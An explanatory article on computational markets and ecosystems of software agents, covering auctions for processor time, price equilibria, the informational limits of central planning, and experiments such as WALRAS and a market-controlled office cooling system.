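# Computational ecosystems: markets among software agents and the limits of central control

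## What are computational ecosystems and computational markets?

A computational ecosystem is a large population of programs that choose among shared computing resources, such as processor time and memory, without a central controller. In a computational market, prices guide those choices. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (Xerox PARC) and at MIT developed both ideas in the 1980s, as offices and laboratories began to link their computers into networks. The researchers borrowed from ecology and economics, which both study how order can arise among many actors who each know only a little.

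*Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* (AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2008) describes a small example of the problem, in which students share a cluster of computers. Each student has jobs to run for several courses, and knows which courses matter most and when each project is due. A student alone on the cluster could submit the jobs in the best order. But a group of students is unlikely to agree on a joint timetable, and the scheduler (the program that decides which job runs next) has no record of what any job is worth to its owner.

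Each of the usual remedies has a drawback. If the scheduler gives every job an equal share of the machine, the shares shrink as demand grows while the overhead stays the same, until hardly anyone gets useful work done. A simple batch queue avoids that waste but treats a job due tonight like a job due next month. Priority labels could distinguish the two, but every owner has a reason to mark everything urgent. AuYoung and colleagues cite a study of more than a hundred users at the San Diego supercomputing centre, who valued their jobs in ways too detailed to express even to a sophisticated priority scheduler. In a market, owners pay for urgency out of a limited budget, so a student who bids high for one job has less left for the next.

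### Agents, resources and open systems

A software agent is a program that makes its own choices to pursue a goal set by its owner or designer. It may be as simple as a job that picks the shorter of two queues. A resource is anything scarce that an agent needs in order to work, such as processor time, memory, network capacity, or a service that another agent provides.

An open system is one whose programs have different owners and goals and may join or leave at any time. This definition combines two accounts. In *The Ecology of Computation*, Huberman stressed knowledge. A closed system has a central scheduler with global knowledge that commands every program, whereas programs in an open system decide locally, using information that is imperfect, sometimes inconsistent and often late. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) put more weight on ownership, describing open systems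 as evolving software, spread over many machines, that serves different owners with different goals. Late information makes coordination hard even among programs that share a goal. When owners' goals conflict, an agent may also have reason to misreport what it needs.

A computational ecosystem consists of many software agents that independently choose among shared resources, using local, delayed and imperfect information. Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) use the word "ecosystems" in *Spawn* because social and biological communities have the same features. A computational ecosystem need not involve money. A computational market is the special case in which agents buy and sell resources or services at prices. In *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, Shneidman, Ng and colleagues describe a typical traded good as the right to use a certain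 amount of resources on a set of machines.

A market can still be partly centralised. Under central allocation, one scheduler or planner decides which agent gets which resource. Under central rule-setting, one authority fixes the rules of exchange but leaves individual allocations to the agents. The distinction is needed for auctions, where the computation is central but the bidders still judge what the goods are worth. As *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) points out, each bidder holds a private valuation, yet a single auctioneer collects the bids and works out the winner by a fixed procedure.

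### Price and equilibrium

A price is what a buyer gives up, in real or virtual money, for a unit of a resource. Miller and Drexler begin their case for prices with opportunity cost. Running one job on a processor means not running another, so the true cost of the first job is the value of the job it displaced. In a competitive market, they argue, prices tend to reflect such costs. An agent that sells a service therefore only needs to check whether the service sells for more than its inputs cost. It does not need to know who else wants the processor, or why. Miller and Drexler took this view from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought prices mattered more as guidance on what to do than as an incentive to work hard.

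An equilibrium is a state in which no agent gains by changing its own choice. It can exist without prices. Suppose 99 agents each have an identical job to run on one of two machines, with speeds 1 and 2, and each job's delay is the number of jobs on its machine divided by the machine's speed. With 66 jobs on the fast machine and 33 on the slow one, every job has a delay of 33. Moving a job to the slow machine would raise its delay to 34, and moving one to the fast machine would raise its delay to 33.5, so no agent gains by switching.

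In a market, equilibrium usually means a price at which supply meets demand. Ygge and Akkermans (2011), in *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control*, describe the standard procedure for finding it. Each agent sends an auctioneer a demand function, which states how much it would buy at each price, and the auctioneer looks for the price at which total demand equals supply. Suppose five hours of processor time are for sale, and at a price *p* one agent would buy 6/*p* hours and another 4/*p*. They would ask for a total of ten hours at a price of 1, and only two and a half at a price of 4. At a price of 2, the first agent buys three hours and the second buys two, which matches the supply. When several resources are for sale, the price of memory can affect the demand for processor time, so the auctioneer may have to revise prices and collect new demands over several rounds.

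If every agent treats prices as given because its own purchases are too small to move them, the resulting allocation is Pareto efficient, which means that no other allocation would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Ygge and Akkermans caution that the theory offers no computational shortcut. When the allocation with the greatest total value is hard to compute, finding it through a market is just as hard.

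### The second-price auction

Many computational markets sell one item at a time, such as the next slice of processor time. An auction is simpler for this than a full set of demand functions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Computational markets generally use the sealed form, in which bidders cannot see each other's bids.

Three agents, A, B and C, bid for one hour of processor time. The hour is worth 10 units to A's owner, 7 to B's and 4 to C's. If all three bid those values, A wins, pays 7 and gains 3, while B and C pay nothing. The table shows what happens when one agent bids something other than its true value and the other two bid theirs.

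| Change | Winner | Price paid | Result for the agent that changed its bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bids 15 | A | 7 | Gains 3, as before |
| A bids 8 | A | 7 | Gains 3, as before |
| A bids 6 | B | 6 | Gains 0 instead of 3 |
| B bids 11 | B | 10 | Loses 3 instead of breaking even |
| B bids 5 | A | 5 | Gains 0, as before |
| C bids 9 | A | 9 | Gains 0, as before |

No change helps the agent that makes it, and two of them hurt it. In general, an agent's bid determines whether it wins, but the price it pays is the highest rival bid, *m*. If its owner values the hour at *v*, the agent gains *v* − *m* by winning, so it should win when *v* is above *m* and lose when *v* is below. Bidding *v* does this whatever *m* is, so the agent doesn't need to know *m*.

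In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, A would do best to bid just over 7, so it has to guess B's bid. Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering*, regard that guesswork as wasted effort. Under second-price rules, a bidder only has to work out the highest price it would be willing to pay, which is information the market can use. They also cite laboratory experiments with human bidders. Second-price sealed auctions gave similar results to the familiar open auctions with rising bids, and both led to more efficient markets than first-price sealed auctions.

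The last row of the table shows a weakness. By bidding 9, C makes A pay two extra units and pays nothing itself. C would have overpaid if A's bid had been lower, but an agent that wants to harm a competitor may accept that risk. One of Drexler and Miller's requirements for a processor market is therefore that a process should not be able to force a high price on a competitor while avoiding that price itself.

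The argument for truthful bidding also covers only a single sale. If a similar hour is auctioned again in the evening, A might do better to bid low now and wait for a cheaper slot. AuYoung and colleagues chose first-price rules for their repeated auctions because they wanted them to clear quickly. They also noted that the incentive advantage of second-price payments does not necessarily hold in settings that change over time.

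### From a paper auction to a network of bidders

The earliest computational market that AuYoung and colleagues know of allocated time on Harvard's PDP-1, an early computer that served one user at a time. Ivan Sutherland described this "futures market", which ran on paper, in 1968. Users received tokens in proportion to the priority of their projects and bid them for particular blocks of time. A higher bid displaced a lower one, and the displaced user could try for a cheaper block at a less popular hour. According to Ygge and Akkermans, users learned over time how to bid well. Miller and Drexler credit the scheme with more efficient use of the machine, but object that users could neither trade tokens nor lower their bids.

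Several other researchers published pricing schemes for computer time in the late 1960s, and then interest faded. Shneidman and colleagues say this happened because the schemes were too complex for the benefits they offered, and because a single body usually controlled each time-shared computer and its users mostly cooperated. These were hardly open systems, and an administrator could settle most disputes.

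Malone, Fikes and Howard (1983) presented Enterprise, a scheduler that let busy personal workstations on a network hand tasks to idle ones. A machine with a task to run broadcast a request for bids, with a description of the task, its estimated processing time and a numerical priority. Idle machines replied with their estimated finishing times. After a fixed wait, the requesting machine awarded the task to the best bidder, usually the one with the earliest finishing time. Waldspurger and colleagues report that in Malone's simulations, sharing tasks this way performed significantly better than running each task on its home machine, over a wide range of settings.

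Enterprise had bids but no prices, so it fell just short of being a computational market. Miller and Drexler show why prices matter with an example of two tasks and two machines, a fast VAX 780 with an attached array processor (special hardware for numerical work) and a slower VAX 750 without one. A high-priority theorem prover runs a little better on the 780, while a lower-priority simulation of fluid flow runs vastly better on it because of the array processor. Enterprise's rules give the 780 to the theorem prover.

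Suppose the theorem prover is worth 10 on the 780 and 9 on the 750, and the simulation is worth 8 on the 780 and 1 on the 750. Enterprise's allocation yields 10 + 1 = 11, while the opposite assignment yields 9 + 8 = 17. Now suppose the 780 charges 5 and the 750 charges 1. The theorem prover nets 5 on the 780 and 8 on the 750, so it takes the 750, while the simulation does best on the 780. A priority number can rank the two tasks, but it doesn't show how much each would lose by taking its second choice.

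Malone and his critics also disagreed about trust. Traders in human markets spend effort protecting themselves from opportunists. Malone argued that computer markets could avoid this effort, since programmers can build agents that do not behave opportunistically. Miller and Drexler agree about software that one person or team writes. But in an open system, they reply, many people write the programs, and those people have opportunistic motives towards one another, so Malone's assumption holds only within something like a single firm.

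### The 1988 volume and its two lines of research

A paper on Enterprise reappeared in *The Ecology of Computation* (1988), a collection edited by Bernardo Huberman of Xerox PARC. The book covered computational ecologies, working distributed systems, and programming languages suited to open systems. In it, Carl Hewitt wrote about offices as open systems, and Barbara Liskov wrote about programs that survive the failure of individual machines. Two lines of research in the book influenced much of the later work.

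Mark Miller, then at Xerox PARC, and Eric Drexler, then at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, asked how to design a good market. They coined the term "agoric system" (from the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place) for software organised as a market on foundations that protect ownership. The first foundation is encapsulation, which stops one program from reading or altering another's contents, and which they compare to property rights. They also noted that a computer system can make some violations impossible, whereas a legal system can only punish them. They proposed auctions for processor time and rents for memory, built on these foundations.

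Huberman and his Xerox colleague Tad Hogg asked how a population of agents behaves, whether or not it uses prices. Their chapter, *The Behavior of Computational Ecologies* (1988), tracks the share of agents using each resource instead of each agent's history. Agents in these models choose resources by estimated payoff, which depends on how many others use the same resource. Crowding usually lowers the payoff, though *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, a later study in this line of work, allows for resources that work better as more agents use them. Agents act on outdated information, and the model is interesting mainly for how this delay affects the whole population.

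The two lines of work soon met. *Distributed Computation as an Economic System* (Huberman and Hogg, 1995) compared networks of programs with human market economies. Huberman and Hogg had already helped build Spawn, a working market for idle workstation time. The Spawn team had reasons to doubt that lessons from human markets would fully apply to programs. Computers decide orders of magnitude faster than people, and programs may be far less varied in their opinions and methods than human traders. The difference between the two lines matters because a market with sound rules can still swing wildly if its agents all react to the same outdated prices. A stable population may still use its resources poorly or leave its members open to theft, and only better rules can fix those failures.

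## Why might central control fail as a system grows?

Researchers have given four main reasons why central allocation might fail in a large population of programs. The planner doesn't know what each job is worth. It may be unable to calculate the best allocation in the time available. The reports it uses may be out of date when they arrive. And it may have no authority over programs that belong to other people. A faster planning computer would help with only some of these problems, and several of them affect markets too.

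### Dispersed knowledge

The argument from knowledge comes from Hayek, who made it against socialist planning in 1945. As Segal (2006) explains in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, Hayek thought that almost everyone has some useful information about the circumstances of a particular time and place that nobody else has. He did not believe that people could pass all of it to a central board that would combine it and issue orders. He wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot, who would learn what they needed to know about everyone else from prices.

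*Markets and Computation* applies the argument to software. Miller and Drexler expected knowledge about priorities and trade-offs to be spread among thousands of programmers, and they thought it was best built into the programs themselves. An operating system that follows fixed, general rules cannot judge the merits of a particular job at a particular moment.

A planner could simply ask each program what it wants. Whether that works depends on how much the programs would have to send.

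Suppose two jobs, X and Y, share 10 units of processor time. X's owner values *x* units at 3 ln *x*, and Y's owner values *y* units at 2 ln *y*, both in the same currency as the price. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A planner who knows both formulas can maximize the total value by moving units between the jobs until the last unit is worth the same to both. That happens when 3/*x* = 2/*y*, and since *x* + *y* = 10, X gets 6 units and Y gets 4.

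In a market, X buys until its last unit is worth only the price *p*, so it asks for 3/*p* units, and Y asks for 2/*p*. Total demand equals the supply of 10 units when the price is 0.5. At that price, X buys 6 units and Y buys 4, which is the same allocation the planner reaches.

The market's allocation was no better than the planner's, but the jobs had to communicate less to reach it. The planner needed both formulas, while an auctioneer needed only how much each job would buy at a few prices. Even this advantage disappears if the planner already knows that every job's value has the form *a*·log *x*, because each job can then send its own *a*, and the planner can divide the 10 units in the ratio 3 to 2. Prices reduce communication the most when owners value resources in ways the planner could not have guessed.

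### How small can the messages be?

In 1960, the economist Leonid Hurwicz began to put Hayek's argument into mathematical form. In his model, each agent knows only its own preferences and resources, and the agents exchange messages until they settle on an allocation. A procedure's message space is the set of messages it may use, and its dimension is the number of real numbers a message must contain.

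Economists usually simplify the problem by asking how much information it takes to verify an allocation. In this version, someone announces prices and what each agent will receive. Each agent checks only its own part and accepts if it could not do better at those prices. Segal shows that for *N* agents trading *L* divisible goods, the announcement needs *N*(*L* − 1) numbers. The prices take *L* − 1, because only relative prices matter. Every agent except the last needs another *L* − 1 for its quantities. Its budget fixes the remaining quantity, and the last agent receives whatever is left. With 100 agents and three goods, the announcement needs 200 numbers, while a full description of the agents' preferences could take infinitely many.

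Mount and Reiter (1974), in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces*, proved that no procedure can reach Pareto-efficient allocations across this class of exchange economies with a smaller message space. Hurwicz independently obtained a similar result. The theorem requires that each agent respond using only its own information and that the messages vary continuously with the agents' circumstances. Without the continuity condition, a procedure could pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.37 and 0.52 became 0.3572. This would lower the dimension of the message space without reducing the amount of information the agents had to send.

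Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, proved the stronger result that competitive pricing is the only procedure that reaches efficient allocations with the smallest message space. His proof adds the condition that no agent may end up with something it likes less than what it started with, and it requires stricter continuity conditions. He also showed that a rule that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the agents' utilities, while leaving nobody worse off, needs a larger message space of *NL* numbers, or 300 in the example with 100 agents.

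These theorems are narrower than they may sound. In *On the informational size of message spaces*, Walker showed that Mount and Reiter's conclusion holds under some definitions of informational efficiency, including the one he found most appealing, but fails under others. Verifying an allocation can also be far easier than finding it. Segal describes problems in which an answer that takes *b* bits to verify may take on the order of 2 to the power *b* bits to find.

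The theorems also assume that agents answer honestly. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, asked how large the message space must be if each agent chooses its messages in its own interest. In general, it must be larger than the basic theorems require.

Indivisible goods are harder to allocate through prices. A job may need a whole machine, or a particular machine together with a particular data set, and half of either is useless. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that any procedure that finds the most valuable allocation must also reveal prices that support it. The prices may have to differ between agents, and the price of a bundle may have to differ from the sum of the prices of its parts. A procedure that divides *L* different items between two agents may need a separate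 price for each of the 2^*L* − 1 possible bundles. With 30 items, that is more than a billion prices, as many numbers as one agent would need to describe all its preferences. In that case, prices are still necessary but no longer provide the saving in communication that Hayek described, even if every agent is honest.

Settling for an approximate answer doesn't always help. With two agents, a seller can guarantee half the greatest possible value by auctioning everything as one bundle. Nisan and Segal show that any better guarantee requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

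Some kinds of demand are much easier to handle. If the items are substitutes, so that a higher price for one never reduces demand for another, one price per item is enough, and the agents can find those prices with a manageable amount of communication. If the items are identical, a procedure can get arbitrarily close to the best allocation, using a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. Prices therefore work far better in a market for interchangeable hours of processor time than in one where jobs need whole bundles of different resources.

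### How WALRAS finds prices

Wellman's *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* describes WALRAS, a program that searches for equilibrium prices. Wellman named it after Léon Walras, the nineteenth-century French economist who first imagined a system of connected markets in equilibrium.

Agents in WALRAS submit demand functions, as in the standard procedure, but each good has its own auction. The auctions don't coordinate, and agents don't negotiate with one another. An agent bidding for one good assumes all other prices stay fixed. The auction finds the clearing price by binary search. It tries a price, checks whether demand is too high or too low, halves the remaining range, and repeats. It then posts the new price. Agents whose plans depend on that price revise their bids in other auctions, which may change other prices.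 The process stops when no agent has a bid to revise and every auction has cleared.

Wellman could guarantee that this process settles down if the goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in one price never lowers net demand for the other goods. The guarantee can fail for complements, such as processor time and memory, because a rise in the price of one may reduce demand for the other. He also found that the effort seemed to depend much more on the number of goods than on the number of agents, though he had no precise theorem showing this.

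Wellman's main example was a transport network with four locations. Two shippers each had to move 10 units of cargo, in opposite directions, and their possible routes shared one link. Costs rose with congestion. In the first version, the shippers split the cost of each link in proportion to their use. Each sent 2.86 units over the shared link, and the total cost was 1,143, compared with a minimum of 1,136. The shippers overused the link because each paid the average cost of a unit, which was less than the extra cost that the unit imposed on everyone.

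Wellman then added carriers, agents that each controlled a link and charged the cost of carrying one more unit. The market now approached the minimum-cost solution, with cargo movements within 10% of the correct ones after 36 rounds of bidding and within 1% after 72. The difference in cost was small in this network, but it came entirely from the market's rules, since the cargo and the roads were unchanged.

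In a later version, Wellman added middlemen who bought capacity on adjoining links and sold complete routes, so that no agent had to deal with more than three goods. This version behaved almost exactly like a distributed algorithm that Robert Gallager had published in 1977 without mentioning markets, and Wellman did not claim that only a market could have solved the problem. WALRAS relied on agents treating prices as fixed, and on costs that did not fall as output grew. An agent large enough to move prices could gain by holding back, and Wellman expected such problems to hamper other forms of decentralisation too.

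### A test in a hundred offices

In the mid-1990s, Bernardo Huberman and Scott Clearwater built a market to control the air conditioning in a large building, in which an agent for each office bought and sold cold air. They accepted that an all-knowing central controller could in principle run the building perfectly, but argued that such knowledge was seldom available. They reported that their market outperformed conventional control.

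Ygge and Akkermans tested this by simulating a building with 100 offices along one air pipe. The outdoor temperature ranged from 22°C to 35°C, and the sun heated different sides of the building at different times. They capped total cooling at 140 units, and each scheme updated its decisions once a minute. Like Huberman and Clearwater, they measured success by how unevenly the offices missed their target temperatures, using the standard deviation of the errors.

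The first scheme used a standard controller in each office, which kept opening the air valve while the room was too warm. With unlimited cold air, these controllers kept temperatures within 0.06°C of the target. When air was limited, offices near the inlet drew enough and those at the far end overheated. The table compares the schemes when air is scarce.

| Scheme | Information each office used | Unevenness of the temperature errors |
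|---|---|---|
| Independent controllers | Its own temperature | The highest |
| Huberman and Clearwater's market | Temperatures and targets across the building, plus an auction | At least 10 times lower than with independent controllers |
| The same bids with no auction | Temperatures and targets across the building | About 10 times lower than in that market |
| Controllers with global data | Its own temperature and target, plus the building's averages | About 10 times lower than in that market |
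| Ygge and Akkermans's market | Its own temperature and target, plus a market price | The same as controllers with global data |

The market did beat independent control, as Huberman and Clearwater had reported. To find out why, Ygge and Akkermans removed or replaced parts of it. Removing the money made no difference, and neither did replacing the agents' bid prices with one fixed price for all buyers and another for all sellers. When they removed the auction, the measured result improved about tenfold, though they warned that this version benefited from a flaw in the measure, which ignored the average temperature. They concluded that the market had done well because its agents learned about conditions in the other offices before the auction started. The independent controllers lacked this information, so the original comparison was unfair.

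Ygge and Akkermans then gave conventional controllers the building's average temperature and average target. These controllers had a much simpler design than Huberman and Clearwater's market and performed about ten times better.

Finally, they designed a market that needed only local data. Each office's agent uses the office's own temperature and target to calculate φ, the change in cooling it would make if cold air were unlimited. It then sends the auctioneer the change it would request at each price. If the offices have the same thermal properties, the price that balances supply and demand is proportional to the average of all the φ values, and each office receives its own φ minus that average, which is the same rule that the controllers with global data follow. Each agent can therefore infer from the price how hot the rest of the building is, without seeing another office's temperature.

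Ygge and Akkermans summed this up as "local information + market communication = global control". The equation assumes that an equilibrium exists and that agents take prices as given, and the exact match also requires that no office has its valve fully open or fully shut. The test is good evidence that a price can replace shared data, but poor evidence that central control fails, because the central scheme performed equally well and only had to collect a temperature and a target from each office and send back averages. The simulated offices were also identical, none joined or left, and all reported honestly. Ygge and Akkermans thought markets might have more of an advantage where those conditions didn't hold.

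### The planner's calculation

A planner with all the facts still has to work out what to do with them. Oskar Lange, an economist who defended central planning, thought computers had solved this problem. Rust (1997), in *Dealing with the Complexity of Economic Calculations*, quotes his reply to Hayek, which was to put the equations on a computer and get the solution "in less than a second". Hayek said in his 1974 Nobel lecture that the real difficulty was finding out the facts, and he didn't rest his case on calculation either.

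Rust shows that Lange was too optimistic. The work needed to compute equilibrium prices from scratch can grow exponentially with the number of goods, even if everyone reports truthfully and an approximate answer is enough. But this bound applies to anyone who computes the prices, including an auctioneer. As Ygge and Akkermans pointed out, using a market does not make a hard problem easier to solve.

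The bound also describes the worst case. If conditions have changed only a little since yesterday, yesterday's prices are a good first guess at today's, for a central planner as well as for a market. Starting from there, Newton's method, a standard numerical technique, can find the new prices with work that grows roughly with the cube of the number of goods. Ten times as many goods would then mean about a thousand times as much work, which is a lot but far from hopeless.

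Miller and Drexler would reply that a market divides the work, since each agent computes its own demand on its own processor. Rust finds this attractive, and conjectures that decentralisation is an efficient way to organise very large parallel computations. But he also gives a counterexample from John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans. Two agents with a shared goal each see a private signal and must choose an action without knowing the other's signal. They need a pair of rules, fixed in advance, that gives the best result on average.

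Suppose two agents each receive one of ten possible signals and choose one of ten possible actions. Each agent then has 10^10 possible rules, so there are 10^20 pairs of rules. Cleverer methods can avoid checking them all, but the problem is NP-hard, and computer scientists believe that the work needed for such problems grows exponentially in the worst case. If both agents send their signals to a centre, it only has to compare 100 pairs of actions for each of 100 pairs of signals, or 10,000 cases. The difficulty in this problem therefore comes from keeping the agents apart. Rust adds that few real agents are so isolated, since in a market they at least see prices.

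### Late reports

The theorems about message size cover how many numbers agents must send, but not how long those numbers take to arrive. Huberman's description of open systems treated late information as a main part of the problem. By the time a planner has collected reports, made a plan and sent out orders, the machines may be doing something else.

Suppose a central computer can process 10,000 reports a second. Collecting one report from each machine takes a tenth of a second with 1,000 machines and 100 seconds with a million. Information that is 100 seconds old is good enough if a typical job runs for several hours, but if a typical job runs for one second, nearly all the jobs in the oldest reports have already finished. The difficulty of central control therefore depends on how old the information is compared with how fast conditions change. Adding computers at the centre or appointing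 local supervisors can shorten the wait, though the supervisors then make some of the decisions.

Prices can also be out of date. Wellman's small transport market needed 72 rounds of bidding to get within 1% of the right answer, and a planner that collected all the information in one round might have finished sooner. When all his agents updated their bids at the same moment, they overcorrected for the same imbalance and prices swung back and forth. He avoided this by calling on agents in random order. The same kind of delay can destabilise populations that have no prices.

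An agent avoids the problem of delayed information only if it can act on what it observes directly. The independent office controllers did that, and they worked very well until cold air ran short. Cooling one office then left less for others, so the controllers needed information from the rest of the building. The building simulation can't show how much delay would have mattered, because every control scheme in it used current readings.

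### Programs with different owners

Even with perfect, up-to-date knowledge and unlimited computing power, a planner can only make requests of software that belongs to someone else, such as a competitor. The owners may also disagree about what the planner should try to achieve. The examples above all had an agreed aim, such as the greatest total value or the most even temperatures, but an owner whose job has to wait has little reason to care about total value.

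Separate ownership also makes the knowledge problem worse, because owners may lie. Segal gives an example with two agents and one item. Agent 1 states what the item is worth to it, and agent 2 takes the item if its own valuation is higher. This needs little communication and works if both are honest. But if agent 1 has to pay the amount it stated whenever it wins, it has a reason to understate its value. Charging it agent 2's valuation, as in a second-price auction, would remove that reason, but agent 2 never stated its valuation. Keeping agent 1 honest therefore requires more information from the agents.

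In another of Segal's examples, an expert has knowledge that a manager needs, but the two have different aims. The quickest method is for the manager to state the goal and the expert to say how to reach it. But an expert who knows the goal can slant the advice towards a result the expert prefers. To prevent this, the manager has to keep the goal secret, and the expert must then reveal almost all of that knowledge, which can take exponentially more communication.

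A designer who controls every agent can avoid these problems. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) studied how to give large numbers of learning programs individual goals that add up to a good result for the whole system. They listed three obstacles to controlling such a system from the centre: limited communication ("we can't all talk"), too little computing power ("we aren't smart enough") and not knowing what algorithm the central computer should run ("we don't know what to think"). The list doesn't include conflicts between owners because the designer sets each agent's goal. Wolpert and Tumer noted that such a designer doesn't need auctions to make the agents tell the truth.

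When owners conflict, they may still accept a central authority that sets rules, runs an auction, enforces payment and excludes cheats. So even without a central planner, the programs don't necessarily have to regulate themselves.

### When command is cheaper than trade

Markets are not always the better way to coordinate work, because trade has costs. The economist Ronald Coase used these costs in 1937 to explain why firms direct their employees instead of buying each piece of work on the open market, and Miller and Drexler take up his explanation. Buyers and sellers have to find each other, negotiate, keep accounts and establish trust, whereas a manager inside a firm can often just give an instruction.

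The same costs arise among programs. Suppose arranging a trade takes a millisecond of processor time. That is negligible for a job that runs for an hour, but it is 100 times as long as the work itself for a subroutine that runs for ten microseconds. Miller and Drexler therefore expected the smallest pieces of software to work under simple commands, without accounts. Larger pieces might keep accounts to help with planning, but would still be too small to justify negotiation. Only still larger units would benefit from bargaining over prices. Miller and Drexler pictured "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", and expected competition to determine the islands' size.

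In their argument, there is no fixed size at which central control must fail. An island can grow as long as its planner's mistakes and delays waste fewer resources than trading would use. More efficient communication or a better scheduling algorithm can move the boundary between central planning and trading in either direction.

### Which arguments depend on size?

The arguments from calculation and delay depend on a system's size, but the number of agents is a poor measure of that size. Calculation gets harder mainly as the number of different goods grows, and delay matters more when conditions change quickly. A larger population can even make a central allocator's work easier. Groves and Hart's *Efficiency of Resource Allocation by Uninformed Demand* studies a team of firms that each send one request, based only on local information, to a resource allocator. The allocator gives each firm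 what it asked for until the resources run out. If the firms calculate their requests appropriately, output per firm approaches the best that any rule could achieve as the number of firms grows, even a rule that uses all the information in the system.

Dispersed knowledge is a problem even with two agents, and it gets worse as their needs become more varied. A million jobs that all value processor time in the same simple way can each send the planner one number, but two jobs that need unusual combinations of 30 items may have to send a billion. If the programs share an owner, the problem is easier because the planner can at least trust what they report.

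The argument from authority depends only on ownership. It applies even to two programs if their owners have different goals. A company that owns every machine and job in a data centre, however large, can put one scheduler in charge of them all, so the argument doesn't apply there.

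## How would a market among programs allocate processor time and memory?

When machines and programs belong to different people, no single scheduler has the authority to decide which programs run and which stay in memory. Miller and Drexler wanted programs and machine owners to decide both by trading. *Markets and Computation* outlines the whole system, and *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) gives detailed rules for selling processor time and memory.

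Drexler and Miller meant these rules as a starting point and expected better strategies to replace many of them. A program that follows the rules buys what it needs at any price its funds allow, so ordinary software keeps working as before. These purchases produce prices that more sophisticated programs can use to decide what is worth doing.

### Who pays whom

Machine owners charge programs for processor time and storage. Each program passes its costs on to the program it serves and may add a royalty for its author. The person who asked for the work pays the final bill.

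Suppose a traveller asks a route planner for directions, and the planner needs data from a map program. The map program spends 2 units on processor time, adds a royalty of 1 and charges the planner 3. The planner spends another 3 on processor time, adds a royalty of 1 and charges the traveller 7. The machine owners receive 5 of those units and the programs' authors receive 2. If the traveller owned the machines and had written both programs, all 7 units would come back. The accounting would add some overhead, but the charges would still show which part of the job used the most resources.

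When one program, the client, asks another for a service, its request includes access to an expense account. The program that provides the service, which Drexler and Miller call the consultant, pays its running costs from that account. A cautious client can limit the bill by setting up a new account with only 5 units in it, but this may cut off a useful computation before it finishes. A consultant that needs at least 8 units can move that sum to an account of its own before it starts. This arrangement depends on capability security, under which a program can draw on an account only if its creator or another program gave it access.

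Round-robin scheduling, a common alternative to selling processor time, gives every running process an equal turn. If two owners have one process each, each gets half the processor. But if one owner starts eight more processes, that owner gets nine tenths of the processor and pays nothing extra. *Markets and Computation* compares such a processor to a common pasture, which each herder has a reason to overgraze. In a market, the owner would have to pay for the extra turns.

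### Bidding for the processor

An auctioneer could sell short slices of processor time to the highest bidder, but a program has to run in order to bid, and it can't run until it has won. Drexler and Miller compared the task to trying to "auction wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". This problem rules out simple versions of open auctions, in which bidders respond to a changing price. A program can leave a sealed bid before it stops, but if the going price stays above that bid, the program never runs again to raise it, which computer scientists call starvation.

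They proposed an escalating-bid auction, in which each bid rises automatically while the program waits:

bid = initial bid + rate × waiting time

The highest bidder gets the next slice of processor time and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose program X starts at 10 and raises its bid by 1 a second, while program Y starts at 4 and raises its bid by 3 a second. Both place their bids at the same moment, while a third program is using the processor. The table shows the outcome for different waits before the processor becomes free.

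| Waiting time | X's bid | Y's bid | Winner | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10 | 4 | X | 4 |
| 2 seconds | 12 | 10 | X | 10 |
| 3 seconds | 13 | 13 | Tie | 13 |
| 5 seconds | 15 | 19 | Y | 15 |

The two bids are equal after 3 seconds, because 10 + 3 = 4 + 9. A high initial bid suits a program that needs to run at once, and a bid that rises quickly suits one that can wait only briefly.

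Drexler and Miller pictured the auction house as a building full of escalators, each moving at its own speed. Bids on the same escalator stay in the same order, so the auctioneer compares only the top bid on each. It places a new bid in that order by converting the initial bid into waiting time. Y's bid of 4, on an escalator that rises by 3 a second, ranks as if Y had bid zero 1.33 seconds earlier. Finding the winner takes time proportional to the number of escalators, and adding a bid to an escalator that already holds *N* bids takes time proportional to log *N*. Both steps therefore take little longer with a thousand programs waiting than with a hundred on the same escalators.

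A rising bid eventually wins if the price of processor time has an upper limit. Drexler and Miller expected an open market to limit the price, because owners would add processors whenever it stayed high. If that failed, the auction house could cap initial bids. Suppose the cap is 20 and the fastest escalator rises by 3 a second. A program that places a bid of 4 on it passes 20 after about 5.3 seconds. From then on, no new bid can get ahead, since new bids start at 20 or below and rise no faster. The program only has to wait for the bids already above its own, and their number is finite.

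This guarantee covers only programs on the fastest escalator, and only while they have money. If a winning program's account can't cover its bid, the auction house replaces the bid with one equal to the account's balance, on an escalator that doesn't move, so the program can starve.

When many programs keep rebidding from zero, the average price of a time slice is about equal to the total amount their bids rise per slice. Suppose 10 programs use an escalator that raises bids by 1 per slice and 5 use one that raises them by 2. Together the bids grow by 10 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 20 per slice, and the programs eventually spend everything they bid, so a slice costs about 20. A program on the slower escalator needs about 20 slices to reach that price, so it gets 5% of the processor, while one on the faster escalator needs 10 and gets 10%. If every program starts from zero on the fastest escalator, they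 take turns, as in round-robin scheduling. Programmers who don't care about prices could make that their default bid.

Prices also vary, so programs that can wait save money. A bid that rises slowly tends to miss short price peaks and win as the price falls, while one that rises quickly is likely to meet the price wherever it is. Programs with fast-rising bids therefore pay more than the average price per slice.

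The usual argument for truthful bidding in a second-price auction only partly applies to escalating bids. A truthful bidder names the most it would pay, but an escalating bid depends on how long the program has waited and can rise above what the job is worth. If Y's job were worth 14, Y would lose 1 unit by winning after 5 seconds at a price of 15. Drexler and Miller suggested that jobs of strictly limited value make fixed bids instead, but those jobs lose the protection against starvation that escalating bids provide.

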